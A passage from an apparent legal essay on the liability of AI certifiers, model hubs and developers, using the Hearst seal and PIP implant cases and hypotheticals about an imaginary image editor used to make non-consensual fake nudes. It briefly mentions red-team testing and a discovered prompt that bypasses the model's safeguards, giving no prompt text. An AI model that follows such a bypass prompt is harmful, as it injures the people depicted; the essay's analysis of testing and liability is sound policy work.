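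The court refused to hold Hearst liable without proof of carelessness. It understood the seal to mean that Hearst had examined samples and found the general design and materials satisfactory. If Hanberry had received one faulty pair of an otherwise good shoe, the seal would still have been accurate. This argument is less useful to an AI certifier, since every copy of a model with the same digests is identical to the one it tested.

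European courts faced a harder case over breast implants. The French company PIP secretly filled its implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP needed approval of its quality system to sell the implants in the EU, and the German certifier TÜV Rheinland gave it. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and did not examine the implants or PIP's purchase records. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000.

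In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices itself, but had to take all necessary steps if it had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. The court left it to each country to decide whether patients could claim damages. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim. In 2020 it accepted in another case that such a certifier could in principle be liable. A Paris appeals court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland said it, too, was a victim of PIP's fraud.

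AI certifiers can learn from this how to respond to warnings. If a researcher reports a prompt that makes Heron-8B help with any fraud, the certifier should promptly re-test the model with it and revoke the certificate if the prompt works. The certifier should also be careful with claims about documentation, because a developer could hide training data much as PIP hid the silicone it used. Claims about behaviour are safer, since the certifier can test the files that people download.

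Liability encourages careful testing, but too much could leave hubs without certifiers. At $500 a test, a single award of $40,000 would use up the fees from 80 tests. Certifiers would need insurance, and insurers would probably demand that certificates make narrow claims and expire soon. A certifier could also limit its liability to the developer by contract, but not its liability to the victim of a fake picture, who has signed no contract.

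### An uncertified model with no complaints

Suppose the company behind Heron-8B also publishes Heron-Edit, an imaginary image editor, on a hub. Visitors can download the weights or use the model in a Space the company runs. The model has no certificate, and nobody has complained about it. A man uses it to make a fake nude of a colleague, who becomes seriously ill from the distress and sues.

In the United States, the man who made the picture is the easiest person for the claimant to hold responsible. If he used downloaded weights, Section 230 would probably block her claim against the hub. If he used the Space, she could argue that the hub helped to make the picture, but it is uncertain whether she would succeed. The model's lack of a certificate would add little to her case because no law required one. A claim against the developer would avoid most of the difficulty with Section 230 because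 the developer made the model. She would still have to show that the developer was careless and that this caused her harm.

In the EU, the hub would keep its protection as long as it did not know that the tool was illegal. But the developer has probably broken the new ban if the Space undresses people on request without adequate safeguards. Regulators would have a weaker case over the weights alone, unless the Commission's guidelines treat them as part of a system.

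### The same model after a failed test

A certifier now reports to the hub that Heron-Edit undressed the person in 70 of 100 test pictures after a plain request, and that neither the model nor the Space blocked anything. The report lists the file digests and the Space's address. The hub does nothing for a month, and another man makes a fake nude of a different woman.

The hub would probably keep its Section 230 protection, since AOL kept its protection after a complaint. The hub would lose that protection if it had made promises of its own. If its page still said "checked for safety" after the report arrived, the woman could sue over that statement, though she might have to show that she or someone else had relied on it. The report would hurt the developer much more if the certifier had sent the developer a copy, because the developer could no longer say that the danger was unexpected.

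The difference in the EU would be large. The report gives the hub specific evidence that the Space is illegal, so the hub should have blocked the Space quickly and told the developer why. After a month without action, the hub would probably lose its protection. It would not automatically be liable, because the woman would still need a claim under national law, such as one for violating her privacy. But the hub could no longer end the case by saying it was only a host.

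The hub would have a harder decision about the weights. If it is unclear whether the ban covers them, a cautious hub could gate them during its review and ask the developer to respond. The hub's own rules against sexual content made without consent would also let it remove the weights, even if the law didn't require it.

### A certified model that causes harm

The developer adds safeguards and submits a new version. The certifier finds no forbidden pictures in 100 tests and issues a certificate, which the hub displays. A few months later, someone finds a prompt that gets around the safeguards and uses it to make a fake nude of a third woman.

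A model can pass certification and still cause this kind of harm. With no failures in 100 tests, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, even for ordinary requests. In a US court, the certificate would help the developer show that it took care. The woman could reply that there were too few tests, or that the developer already knew about the wording. SB 813 would let a California court consider a qualifying audit, but the judge or jury would still decide.

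The certifier would risk liability if it had tested carelessly or claimed too much, for example by falsely stating that the model "cannot undress people" instead of accurately reporting "no forbidden pictures in 100 tests with these requests". A misrepresentation claim would be harder for the woman than for Hanberry, who bought shoes with a seal on them, because the woman never chose the model or read its certificate. Section 230 would probably protect the hub for displaying the certifier's statement, but not for a slogan of its own such as "guaranteed safe".

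In the EU, the woman might not need to prove that the developer was careless. If the developer supplied Heron-Edit as part of its business after 9 December 2026, she could claim for medically recognised psychological harm under the new product liability rules. She would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused her illness. The certificate would be evidence about the model's safety, but careful testing would not in itself be a defence.

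The certificate would be more useful under the ban on undressing tools, because the law requires reasonable and adequate safeguards, not perfect ones. The developer would still have to respond to the reported misuse, for example by fixing the Space and publishing a safer version of the weights. The hub would keep its protection if it blocked the vulnerable Space promptly after learning of the problem, but a valid certificate would not excuse waiting until the expiry date.
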